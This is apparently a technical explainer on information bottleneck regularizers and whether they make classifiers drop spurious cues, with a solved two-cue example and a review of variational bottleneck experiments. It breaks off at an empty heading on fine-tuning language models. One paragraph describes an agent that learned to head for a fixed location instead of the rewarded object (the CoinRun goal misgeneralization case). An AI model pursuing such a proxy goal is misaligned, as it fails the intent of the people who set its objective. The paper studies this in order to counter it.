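# Information bottleneck regularizers for discarding spurious information

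## What an information bottleneck is and why it might remove misleading cues

An information bottleneck is a training penalty on how much information a model's internal representation contains about its input. Researchers have used it to compress data and limit overfitting, and have proposed it as a way to make models ignore features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not in all other data.

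Cows are the standard illustration of misleading cues. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial image-labelling service. For cows in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside picture, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

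To measure how much a change of location affects a classifier, Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained the classifier on pictures from some locations and tested it on the same species at others. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. Scenery is therefore probably not the whole explanation, since cropping removes most of it but not the differences in lighting and camera.

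*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) describes the cow case as a network that learned to tell cows from camels by the color of the background. Beery and colleagues did not train such a network (the cow labels came from ClarifAI), but it is a good thought experiment. The animal's shape is the *intended cue*, the feature the designers want the model to rely on. The background is a *proxy cue*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but may not elsewhere.

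An *environment* is a source of data with its own statistics, such as one farm's photographs or one camera's. Ahuja and colleagues call a cue invariant if the expected label given that cue is the same in every environment, and spurious if it varies. They judge a classifier by its error in the environment where it does worst, which may be one absent from training.

Testing a network on data like its training data does not reveal whether it relies on a proxy. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of the same kind but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned locations instead of shapes. Classifying by either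 location or shape works perfectly on the training images and on test images from the same source, so only an out-of-distribution test, on data whose statistics differ from the training data, can show which rule the network learned.

Training tends to settle on the proxy because, according to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a classifier that can fit most examples confidently from the proxy soon has a flat loss on them, which leaves little gradient to push it toward the intended cue. It then memorizes the few exceptions. Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) tested mainstream vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on specially constructed images and found them susceptible to misleading co-occurrence to varying extents. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language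 Models* (2026) points to datasets in which objects repeatedly appear against the same backgrounds.

So the designer of the cow classifier wants a regularizer (an extra term in the training loss) that favors discarding the grass and keeping the shape, because the data don't. Ideally, nobody would have to identify grass as the misleading cue. The usual remedy, rebalancing the data until the correlation disappears, often requires knowing in advance which correlation will break. A general penalty on information can be applied without that knowledge.

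Misleading cues matter more when the model acts. An agent rewarded for reaching an object that always stands in the same spot can learn to head for the spot instead. It may keep doing so competently after someone moves the object, a failure that experimenters have produced in the video game CoinRun. Both goals earn the same reward in training, just as a classifier can reach the same training accuracy by using shape or grass. A penalty that reliably removed proxies would therefore give developers a way to influence which goal an agent learns.

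### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The penalty needs a unit of account, which information theory provides.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable Y with probabilities p(y), it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information*, I(A;B), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It equals H(B) − H(B|A), where H(B|A) is the average entropy of B that remains once A is known. Suppose half the photographs show cows and half show camels, all on grass or sand, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. Knowing the background then reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.47, so the background and the label share 0.53 bits.

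*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how far a probability distribution p is from another, q. It is defined as D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q) and is zero only when the two are the same. If p is 90:10 and q is 50:50, the divergence is 0.53 bits. This matches the previous figure because mutual information is an average KL divergence, here between the label probabilities after seeing the background and those before seeing it.

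### The objective

Lossy compression requires someone to first specify what counts as distortion, but for speech, for example, nobody has a correct list of the acoustic details that matter. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) addresses this problem by using another variable to define relevance. If the goal is to recognize words, the relevant part of the sound is whatever predicts the transcript, and the code can drop the rest.

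In the notation used for neural networks, an encoder turns the input X into a representation Z, possibly with some added randomness, and a predictor works out the label Y from Z alone. The encoder should minimize

β I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

The left-hand term is the compression penalty, which increases with the amount of information Z holds about the input, while the other term rewards information Z holds about the label. Calculating these quantities exactly is impractical for large networks, so the trainable version, the variational information bottleneck, uses bounds on them.

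The weight β is the penalty for each bit of information Z keeps about X. Tishby and colleagues put their multiplier on the prediction term instead, minimizing I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), so their β is the reciprocal of this one. The form above also appears in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019). From here on, a larger β means more compression, even where a paper uses the opposite convention.

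Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, interpret the multiplier as an exchange rate. In the convention used here, the optimum discards one bit of information about the input whenever doing so loses less than β bits of information about the label. When β is zero, the objective doesn't penalize stored information, so nothing pushes the encoder to discard any. When β is 1 or above, a blank representation is optimal, because Z can never hold more information about the label than about the input, so the penalty for storing information is always at least as large as the gain in prediction. The exact objective can therefore give a useful trade-off only when β is between 0 and 1.

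### What the smallest sufficient representation keeps

A representation is *sufficient* if it loses no information about the label, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is *minimal* if it has the smallest I(X;Z) of all sufficient representations. The raw photograph is sufficient for deciding between "cow" and "camel" but far from minimal. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives these definitions and shows that the bottleneck objective leads to a minimal sufficient representation as β shrinks toward zero.

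For discrete inputs and labels, the minimal sufficient representation puts two inputs x and x′ in the same group exactly when they have the same label probabilities, p(y|x) = p(y|x′). Shalizi and Crutchfield give the formal result. Merging two inputs with different label probabilities replaces both predictions with an average, which loses information about the label, so the representation is no longer sufficient. Separating two inputs with identical label probabilities uses extra bits without improving prediction, so the representation is not minimal. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) describes this grouping as the coarsest sufficient partition of the inputs.

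The bottleneck groups inputs by their label probabilities, not by their most likely label. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) illustrates the difference with two inputs whose chances of a positive label are 0.51 and 0.99. A classifier that only has to name the more likely class can merge them without losing accuracy. If a model must forecast the probability, merging them increases its loss by exactly the amount of label information that the merged code discards. When the two inputs are equally common, the merged group has a 0.75 chance of a positive label and the increase is 0.27 bits. Merging also saves one bit of storage, so once β exceeds 0.27, merging the two is better than keeping them fully apart, even though the forecasts get worse.

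Tishby and colleagues found that the same principle applies when the code is not fully sufficient. In their solution, the probability of assigning an input x to a code z falls off exponentially with the KL divergence between p(y|x) and p(y|z), divided by β. They derived KL divergence as the measure of distortion rather than choosing it in advance. A higher β blurs more of the differences between inputs with similar label probabilities. For continuous inputs, *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* notes that minimizing the objective has no formal connection to finding minimal sufficient statistics.

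### Noise, redundant cues and proxies that predict

Whether any of this helps with grass depends on how the grass relates to the label in the training data.

Some features of a photograph, such as sensor noise or the tilt of the camera, have nothing to do with its label. Achille and Soatto call a feature a nuisance if it has zero mutual information with the label. They prove that a sufficient representation Z of an input X with label Y can hold at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) bits about any nuisance. If the input carries 1 bit about the label and the representation stores 1.2 bits about the input, at most 0.2 bits can concern the camera's tilt. Reducing I(X;Z) while keeping the representation sufficient therefore lowers this limit. The bound doesn't cover a proxy cue, because a proxy cue predicts the label in the training environment and so isn't a nuisance there.

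A cue can also predict the label and still be redundant. If the animal's shape determines the label, the background provides 0.53 bits about the label on its own but adds nothing once the shape is known. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, expresses this as I(R,F;Y) = I(F;Y) and I(R,F;X) ≥ I(F;X), where F is the informative cue and R is the redundant one. Keeping both cues does not improve prediction and may require extra bits, so a compression penalty favors dropping R. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) adds that keeping redundant variables is risky, because their relation to the relevant variables can change even while the relevant variables still predict the label as before.

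This is the best case for the bottleneck, and it requires a *fully informative intended cue*, one that contains everything the input says about the label. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled datasets meet this condition because annotators look at the object and ignore its surroundings. Their exception is a blurred object, where the annotator may rely on the background. However, the condition concerns the photograph, and the predictor has only what the encoder extracts from it, so if the encoder detects shapes poorly, the grass still helps predict the label.

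Two cues can also each be redundant given the other, as shape and background are when every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Either cue alone takes 1 bit to encode and predicts perfectly, so the objective does not favor one over the other. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*. They compare biased training data with ideal data in which every combination of animal and background occurs, and assume that p(y|x) is the same in both. The minimal sufficient representation is the same for both if the training data cover every input in the ideal data, but if some inputs never appear in training, the representation learned from the training data can include spurious features or miss robust ones.

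Minimality does not remove a proxy that adds predictive power in training even after the model has taken the intended cue into account. Suppose many of the animals are half hidden, and an ambiguous brown shape is a cow 95% of the time on grass and 60% of the time on sand. The two kinds of picture have different label probabilities, so a minimal sufficient representation must distinguish them, which means keeping information about the background. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, describe the same problem in genetics. Wild-derived mice weigh less than laboratory mice and also carry different mutations, so a mutation can predict low body mass without causing it. The bottleneck preserves that information because its objective measures only statistical dependence.

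The hope that bottlenecks can remove proxy cues thus rests on noise and redundancy. Whether it extends to proxies that really do predict the label in training is an open question. The obvious thing to try is raising β, but I(X;Z) is the sum of I(Z;Y), the label information in the representation, and I(X;Z|Y), everything else the representation holds about the input, and the penalty weights both equally. Strong compression may therefore suppress useful features together with the nuisances, as *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) notes. Which features are lost first depends on how much each stored bit improves prediction on the training data. If a cow is half hidden in a bright green field, the cow may well improve prediction less per bit than the field does, and so be lost first.

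## Which cue a compression penalty keeps: an example with two cues

An example with two cues needs only three probabilities, so it is small enough to solve completely and check with a calculator.

Half the photographs show cows (Y = 1) and half show camels (Y = 0). The encoder receives two bits about each photograph. The intended cue G is 1 if the animal's shape looks like a cow's and 0 if it looks like a camel's. It matches the label 90% of the time, because some animals are half hidden. The proxy cue P is 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and it matches the label 95% of the time. The two cues are independent given the label, so within each class a misleading shape is equally common on grass and on sand.

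A photograph shows a cow and has both cues at 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.4275. It shows a camel and has both cues at 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0025. So 43% of photographs have both cues at 1, and 99.4% of those show cows. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| Shape (G) | Background (P) | Share of photographs | Chance of a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow (1) | grass (1) | 43% | 0.994 |
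| camel (0) | grass (1) | 7% | 0.679 |
| cow (1) | sand (0) | 7% | 0.321 |
| camel (0) | sand (0) | 43% | 0.006 |

When the cues disagree, the background is right about two times in three.

The label has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the shape leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so I(G;Y) = 0.531. Knowing the background leaves 0.286 bits, so I(P;Y) = 0.714. With both cues, the remaining uncertainty is 0.052 bits for the 86% of photographs where they agree and 0.906 bits for the other 14%. That averages 0.171 bits, so I(G,P;Y) = 0.829. The shape, which is the intended cue, is not fully informative, because the background adds 0.298 bits to what it provides. The shape adds only 0.115 bits to what the background provides.

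### The best code at each penalty weight

Suppose first that the encoder is deterministic, so that it sorts the four kinds of photograph into groups and passes on only the group. The objective is to maximize

I(Z;Y) − βH(Z).

Strouse and Schwab introduced this version in *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016). It penalizes the entropy of the representation instead of I(X;Z). The two penalties are equal when the encoder adds no noise. *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (2016) gives an elementary argument that some deterministic code is always optimal for this objective, so it is enough to compare deterministic codes.

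There are 15 ways to group four inputs. Four of them, counting the blank code, are best at some β. The table lists these four and the code that keeps only the shape, and its last two columns give the accuracy of a predictor trained on each code. In the "new environment", the background is unrelated to the animal, while the shape is as reliable as before.

| What the code keeps | H(Z) | I(Z;Y) | Best for β | Training accuracy | Accuracy in new environment |
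|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues in full | 1.584 | 0.829 | below 0.094 | 95% | 50% |
| Both cow, both camel, or disagreement | 1.444 | 0.816 | 0.094 to 0.230 | 92.5% | 70% |
| Background only | 1 | 0.714 | 0.230 to 0.714 | 95% | 50% |
| Shape only | 1 | 0.531 | never | 90% | 90% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 0.714 | 50% | 50% |

Each boundary is the label information lost divided by the storage saved. Merging the two kinds of disagreement removes a one-bit distinction from 14% of the photographs, which saves 0.14 bits. It loses 0.013 bits about the label, a ratio of 0.094. Going from the resulting three-way code to the background alone saves 0.444 bits and loses 0.102, a ratio of 0.230. Dropping the background saves the last bit and loses 0.714, a ratio of 0.714.

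Keeping only the shape is never best, because the background also takes one bit to store and provides 0.183 more bits about the label. Raising β lowers both scores equally, so the background scores 0.183 higher at every β.

The accuracy columns show that a little compression improves accuracy in the new environment, but more compression undoes the improvement. With no compression, the predictor follows the background whenever the cues disagree, so it does no better than chance in the new environment. The three-way code removes the information about which cue points to a cow when the two disagree. The predictor then has to guess at random on those photographs, and its accuracy in the new environment rises to 70%.

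A developer would have trouble finding that helpful range. On validation data from the training environment, the three-way code is the least accurate of the three codes that keep the background, so choosing β by validation accuracy would favor the other two.

The damage from stronger compression is clearer in forecasts of the label's probability. In the new environment, the average log loss is 1.14 bits with both cues in full, 0.88 with the three-way code and 2.20 with the background alone. Always forecasting 50:50 would give a loss of 1 bit, and forecasting from the shape alone would give 0.47. Keeping only the background nearly doubles the loss of the uncompressed model, because the predictor then assigns 95% probability to the label the background indicates, even though the background no longer predicts the label.

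*Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck* (Tan, Tegmark and Chuang, 2022) compares a fixed storage limit with a penalty per bit and shows that the penalty misses many codes that a limit would select. In the two-cue example, one such code always keeps the background but adds the shape only for photographs on sand. It takes 1.292 bits and provides 0.771 bits about the label. It is the best code available under a limit of 1.3 bits, but no β selects it. In the paper's own examples, almost the whole frontier of best codes consisted of stretches that a penalty cannot reach. A limit still would not select the shape alone, because any limit that leaves room for the shape alone also leaves room for the background alone, which predicts the label better.

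### Ranking by prediction per bit

The last code to survive as β rises is the one with the highest ratio I(Z;Y)/H(Z). This ratio is 0.714 for the background and 0.531 for the shape.

As β falls further, the encoder's next addition is the one that gains the most label information per extra bit stored. Adding the whole shape cue to the background gains 0.115 bits of label information for 0.584 bits of storage, or 0.197 per bit. Recording only whether the cues agree on a cow, agree on a camel or disagree gains 0.230 per bit, so the encoder switches to that code first.

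*Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) reports a similar order in gene regulation. A compressed variable limited to one bit captures only part of the most relevant feature. With more capacity, it first captures finer detail about that feature, and it starts on the next feature only after the first is complete. The information captured rises in sharp steps with plateaus between them.

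All these rankings use training data, so when a penalty favors the intended cue, it is because of how the two cues happen to compare in that data.

### Changing how the cues relate to the label

Swapping the two reliabilities reverses the result. If the shape matches the label 95% of the time and the background 90%, the thresholds stay the same, but the shape is now the only cue kept between β = 0.230 and 0.714. The switch from one cue to the other happens exactly where the reliabilities are equal.

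Even here, dropping the background improves only the predictor's confidence, lowering the log loss from 0.50 bits to 0.29. Accuracy in the new environment is already 95% without any penalty, because an uncompressed predictor follows the shape when the cues disagree. The three-way code, which helped before, now reduces accuracy to 72.5%.

The source of the proxy's correlation matters as much as its strength. Suppose the shape determines the label and the background is a noisy copy of the shape, matching it 95% of the time. The background predicts the label on its own as well as it did in the original example. But the shape now takes 1 bit to store and provides 1 bit of information about the label, while storing the background as well takes another 0.286 bits and adds no information about the label. The best code therefore keeps only the shape for every β between 0 and 1.

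This is the fully informative case that Kudo describes, and Ahuja and colleagues use a two-bit example of the same kind. In theirs, a whole range of linear classifiers that put some weight on the proxy make no training errors, and adding more training environments doesn't narrow the range. (Their theorems for linear classifiers combine a storage charge with an invariance constraint.)

The penalty can discard the background even when the shape is an imperfect predictor. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of the photographs at random, so that the shape again matches the label 90% of the time. If the background still matches the shape 95% of the time, it matches the label 86% of the time and adds nothing once the shape is known. The penalty then keeps the shape alone for every β up to 0.531. In the original example the shape was equally reliable, but the background was worth storing because it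 also helped on photographs where the shape did not match the label.

Now let the shape and the background agree on every training photograph, the tie described earlier. At least four rules fit the training data equally well:

- follow the shape
- follow the background
- answer "cow" only if both cues point to a cow
- answer "cow" if either does

The rules differ only on photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass. These photographs have zero probability in training, so they contribute nothing to either term of the objective. The penalty therefore can't favor one rule over the other, and any preference between them comes from outside the objective.

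Ties like this may be more common than the example suggests, because most real training sets contain each input only once. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, point out that the label is then a function of the input as far as the training data show. They prove that a representation that copies the label is then optimal for every β from 0 to 1, so changing β doesn't trade prediction against compression. When the label is only nearly a function of the input, the optimal solutions all stay close to that point.

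A sufficiently flexible encoder can copy the training labels either by recognizing shapes or by looking at the background and memorizing the exceptions. Both methods store 1 bit and provide 1 bit about the label, so the exact objective rates them equally, although only recognizing shapes would help on a new farm.

### Storage and difficulty are different costs

So far the encoder has received the shape as a ready-made bit. Real encoders have to infer the shape from pixels, which is usually harder than detecting green.

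Suppose the shape cue G is the exclusive or (XOR) of two fair, independent bits A and B, so that G is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit alone provides any information about the label. A flexible encoder can compute the XOR and store the result in one bit. Every number in the earlier tables stays the same, because the penalty depends only on how much information the encoder stores, regardless of how much computation is needed to produce it.

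An encoder that can only select raw bits would have to store both A and B to keep the shape. In the favorable case, the shape matches the label 95% of the time and the background matches it 90% of the time. The flexible encoder keeps the shape alone for β between 0.230 and 0.714. The selecting encoder keeps A, B and the background up to β = 0.188, then only the background up to 0.531. It never keeps the shape, which is the intended cue, without the background. The data and the penalty are the same for both encoders, so the difference comes from what each encoder can compute.

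As *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* notes, mutual information does not change under any invertible transformation. Encrypting every photograph with a fixed key would leave I(X;Y) and the set of achievable trade-offs unchanged, but it would make the cows far harder for a network to recognize.

Difficulty still affects what a network learns, through the training process. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a small two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. The true label is an XOR, and the data also contain a proxy that a linear rule can use. During training, the proxy competes with the XOR and eventually suppresses it. The paper proves that the proxy inevitably dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.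 Training can therefore fail to learn a cue that takes one bit to store, even if the bottleneck objective would favor it.

One can also charge for complexity directly. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as if it minimized the length of a two-part message: a description of the prediction rule, followed by the training labels encoded with its help. Up to a constant, the expected length is

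L(p) + N × D,

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p, N is the number of training examples and D is the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the rule's forecasts. They estimate L(p) from how much excess loss a network accumulates before it has learned the rule, so a simple rule is one that a network learns from few examples.

The rule's description adds bits to the message once, while poor forecasts add bits on every example. A simple shortcut therefore gives the shorter message when there is little data, but with more data a better, more complex rule can save enough bits to make up for its longer description. In the favorable case, the shape provides 0.183 more bits about the label than the background does. If the XOR rule takes 100 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter message after about 550 examples.

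An information bottleneck applies both its storage penalty and its prediction reward to every example, so it has no such turning point. Collecting more data with the same statistics does not change how it ranks the cues.

Marty and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. Each image also contained a color correlated with the label and a small watermark drawn from a bank of patterns. The color was easy to learn. The watermarks predicted the label well, but the network had to learn many patterns to use them.

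In one set of experiments, networks relied on color when data were scarce and on the digit's shape once they had enough. In another, more data eventually moved them from the shape to the watermarks. Across the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change. So a complexity penalty favors the intended cue only within a range of dataset sizes, because networks use a simpler proxy when they have too little data and can move to a more complex one when they have too much.

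A cue that is complicated to compute can still take few bits to store, so a bottleneck may keep it instead of a simple cue that takes more bits. The published counterexamples work because the proxy takes fewer bits to store than the intended cue.

### Encoders that add noise

Most bottlenecks in neural networks use random encoders and penalize I(X;Z), which equals H(Z) − H(Z|X). The second term is the randomness that the encoder adds. Strouse and Schwab point out that the ordinary objective therefore encourages noise compared with the entropy version, which penalizes H(Z) alone.

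For example, an encoder could toss a fair coin for each photograph and pass on the background after heads and a blank after tails. The coin accounts for 1 of the representation's 1.5 bits of entropy, so the penalty applies only to the other 0.5 bits. The representation provides 0.357 bits about the label, while a deterministic code with at most 0.5 bits of entropy provides at most 0.007 bits.

Random encoders thus fill the gaps between the deterministic codes. In *Bottleneck Problems*, Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) prove that the best achievable prediction is a concave function of the storage budget, so additional bits have diminishing returns. They also prove that the best encoder provides at least I(X;Y)/H(X) bits about the label per stored bit. This ratio is 0.523 here.

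Noise in the encoder also raises the penalty β at which it stores nothing. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) show in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that an encoder stores something only while β is below the highest achievable ratio of I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z). This limit is at least the square of the maximal correlation, which is the strongest correlation between any function of the input and any function of the label. This lower bound is 0.64 for an encoder that receives only the shape, 0.81 for one that receives only the background and 0.858 for one that receives both. The deterministic encoder stopped storing anything at 0.714.

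Wu and colleagues observed this limit in practice on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They randomly corrupted 20% of the training labels and predicted that a variational information bottleneck would stop learning at β = 0.954. Their networks stopped learning at that value, to three decimal places.

Just below the limit in the two-cue example, the first information the encoder stores is a very noisy version of the score 0.67p + 0.32g, where p and g are the background and the shape, each coded as +1 for cow and −1 for camel. This score is the function that achieves the maximal correlation. It gives the background slightly more than twice the weight of the shape, so its sign matches the background when the cues disagree.

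In the solution that Tishby and colleagues derived, an input's chance of receiving each code depends on its label probabilities. The four kinds of photograph have different label probabilities, so an encoder that stores anything useful about the label represents all four differently. The two cues therefore fade together, and no β removes one while keeping the other, whereas with deterministic codes the shape disappeared while the background remained.

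This also changes the number of steps. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, show that as the penalty falls, each abrupt change adds the component of the input most strongly correlated with the label among those not yet learned. They conjecture that the number of these changes is at most one less than the number of classes. With two classes, there would then be a single onset followed by gradual growth, instead of the three thresholds above.

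They tested the theory on four classes of handwritten digits with different amounts of label noise. As they relaxed the penalty, their networks began to learn the classes in order of how reliable the training labels were, starting with the most reliable.

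## The variational information bottleneck in image and text classifiers

The two-cue example was small enough to solve exactly. For large networks, *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both mutual informations with bounds that gradient descent can optimize. Researchers first tried this loss in classifiers and later added it to game-playing agents and to reward models for language models.

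### Deriving the loss

For each input x, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, p(z|x), and draws the code Z from it.

The prediction term is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). The data fix H(Y), so only H(Y|Z) matters. It depends on p(y|z), the true label probabilities given a code, and finding those means averaging over all the inputs that could have produced the code. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) instead trains a second network, the decoder, to output estimates q(y|z). The decoder's average log loss equals H(Y|Z) plus the average KL divergence from p(y|z) to q(y|z). Since KL divergence is never negative,

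I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)],

where E is an average over the data and the encoder's noise. The better the decoder, the tighter the bound.

The compression term, I(X;Z), is the average KL divergence from p(z|x) to p(z), the distribution of codes over all inputs together. The VIB puts a fixed distribution r(z), the prior, in place of p(z), which gives

I(X;Z) ≤ E[D(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

The right-hand side is too large by D(p(z)‖r(z)), so the bound is exact only if the pooled codes for all inputs follow the prior.

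Combining the two bounds and dropping the constant H(Y) gives the loss to minimize:

E[−log q(y|z)] + β E[D(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

The first term is the usual classification loss and the second is the compression penalty.

Alemi and colleagues use Gaussian distributions to make the penalty easy to compute. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the code, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. Training requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's weights, but a random draw has no gradient. The *reparameterization trick* solves this by drawing a number ε from a standard Gaussian and computing the code as z = μ + σε. The code has the same distribution as before but is now a smooth function of μ and σ.

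A training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs with their labels.
2. Run the encoder to get μ and σ for each input.
3. Draw ε and compute z = μ + σε.
4. Run the decoder on z and compute the log loss on the true label.
5. Add β times the KL divergence between the code's distribution and the prior.
6. Adjust the weights of both networks to reduce the total.

At test time, Alemi and colleagues averaged the predictions from 12 draws. Later users often skip the noise and decode the mean.

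### The cost of one Gaussian dimension

The KL divergence for one dimension is

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

This is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

| Mean (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.49 |

A dimension that outputs the same noise for every image adds no penalty. The penalty rises when the encoder moves the mean away from zero or makes the code more precise.

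Suppose the encoder uses one dimension to pass on a single fair bit, such as whether the background is grass. It sets the mean to +μ for grass and −μ for sand. For the decoder to read the bit correctly 99.9% of the time, μ must be about three times σ. The smallest penalty that allows this is 1.66 bits, at μ = 0.95 and σ = 0.32, although the code holds at most 1 bit about the picture. The penalty is larger because the prior has a single peak at zero, while the codes cluster around two values. The excess would be the same if the bit described the animal's shape, so the looseness of the bound does not favor shape over background.

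### Ordinary test error and adversarial perturbations

Alemi and colleagues first tried the VIB on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With a 256-dimensional code and β = 0.001, the error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for a network without the bottleneck and 1.34% for one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Above β ≈ 0.01 the error rate rose sharply, because the code then held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. If each image had only one possible label, the exact objective would keep the label until β reached 1. With a two-dimensional code, the networks still classified well at β = 0.1. The same β can therefore produce different amounts of compression in different networks.

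A VIB classifier was also trained on features from an existing network for ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With β = 0.01, it reached 80.12% accuracy and used about 45 bits per image. With β = 0, it reached 78.87% and used over 10,000 bits. Identifying one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits, so even the compressed code had room for about 35 bits of other information, enough to describe an image's background.

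Alemi and colleagues also attacked the ImageNet classifiers with adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes computed to produce a chosen wrong answer, here "soccer ball". The attack succeeded on 17 of 30 images against the VIB classifier and on every image against the classifiers without a bottleneck. The perturbations for the VIB classifier were also nearly seven times as large as those for the same classifier without the bottleneck. The VIB classifier was only partly robust, since the attack still changed its answer on the other 13 images, but to a different wrong class. On the digits, some robustness remained even as β approached zero, which they attribute to the mathematical form of the classifier.

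Neither kind of test removes the correlation between a proxy cue, such as a green field, and the label. The ordinary test images come from the same source as the training images, and an adversarial perturbation slightly changes individual pixels but leaves the field green.

### Digits with misleading colors

Arpit, Xiong and Socher (2019), in *Entropy Penalty*, came closer to the question by testing on digits whose colors no longer matched their labels. Their penalty is a different stand-in for I(X;Z). When the encoder adds no noise, penalizing I(X;Z) amounts to penalizing H(Z), which equals H(Z|Y) + I(Z;Y). The loss then becomes, up to a constant,

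(1 − β) H(Y|Z) + β H(Z|Y).

The second term is an entropy that measures how much the representation varies within a class. If each class's representations are roughly Gaussian, reducing their variance reduces this entropy, so the penalty is the average squared distance between a representation and its class mean. Arpit and colleagues apply it to the first hidden layer. They found that it did not work on the last layer, and conjectured that any excess information in the first layer passes to later ones.

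They argue that such a penalty filters out features only weakly correlated with the label. In their analysis of a linear model, each input feature indicates the correct one of two labels with its own probability p, and Gaussian noise is added to it. The penalty multiplies the square of each feature's weight by the sum of 4p(1 − p) and the variance of that noise. The first term is 1 for a feature that is right half the time and 0 for one that is always right, so a large β drives the weights of weak features toward zero. Their experiments with deep networks on the same artificial data showed a similar pattern.

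The filter removes misleading cues only if they are the weak ones, which Arpit and colleagues state as an assumption. This assumption is false in the two-cue example. The shape is right 90% of the time, so 4p(1 − p) is 0.36, while the background is right 95% of the time, which gives 0.19. The filter therefore suppresses the shape, the intended cue, nearly twice as strongly as the background.

The experiment used MNIST digits with added color. Each class had two foreground colors and two background colors of its own, and every training image combined one of each at random, so a network could identify the digit from color alone. In the recolored test set, the colors were unrelated to the digit. Arpit and colleagues also tested on the original black-and-white digits, on MNIST-M (digits over patterned backgrounds) and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

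With the penalty, accuracies on these four test sets were, from lowest to highest, 60.94%, 85.94%, 93.75% and 96.88%, while most of the other methods did little better than guessing. All four accuracies are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they come from small batches of images and are less precise than they look. Still, the penalized network clearly relied on the shape of the digits far more than the others did.

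The VIB was among the methods whose accuracy fell close to chance on the recolored digits. Its bottleneck came after the last convolutional layer. The paper's own penalty also failed when applied late in the network, so the position of the bottleneck may explain part of the difference.

The result also depends on how the colors were designed. Both color and shape identify the training digits almost perfectly, so the exact objective would score them about equally. The penalty distinguishes them here by how much each varies within a class at the first layer. Arpit and colleagues explain that they gave each class several colors because a single color would be a low-variance feature, which networks learn first with or without the penalty. A deeper encoder could merge a class's two background colors into one signal, but the first layer has little ability to do so. The experiment therefore shows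 the penalty removing color only in data where color was made to vary within each class.

Arpit and colleagues used the shifted test set to choose which models to report, so the reported accuracies also depended on information that a developer would not have. The method failed when they trained on the house numbers instead of the colored digits.

### Fine-tuning language models on little data

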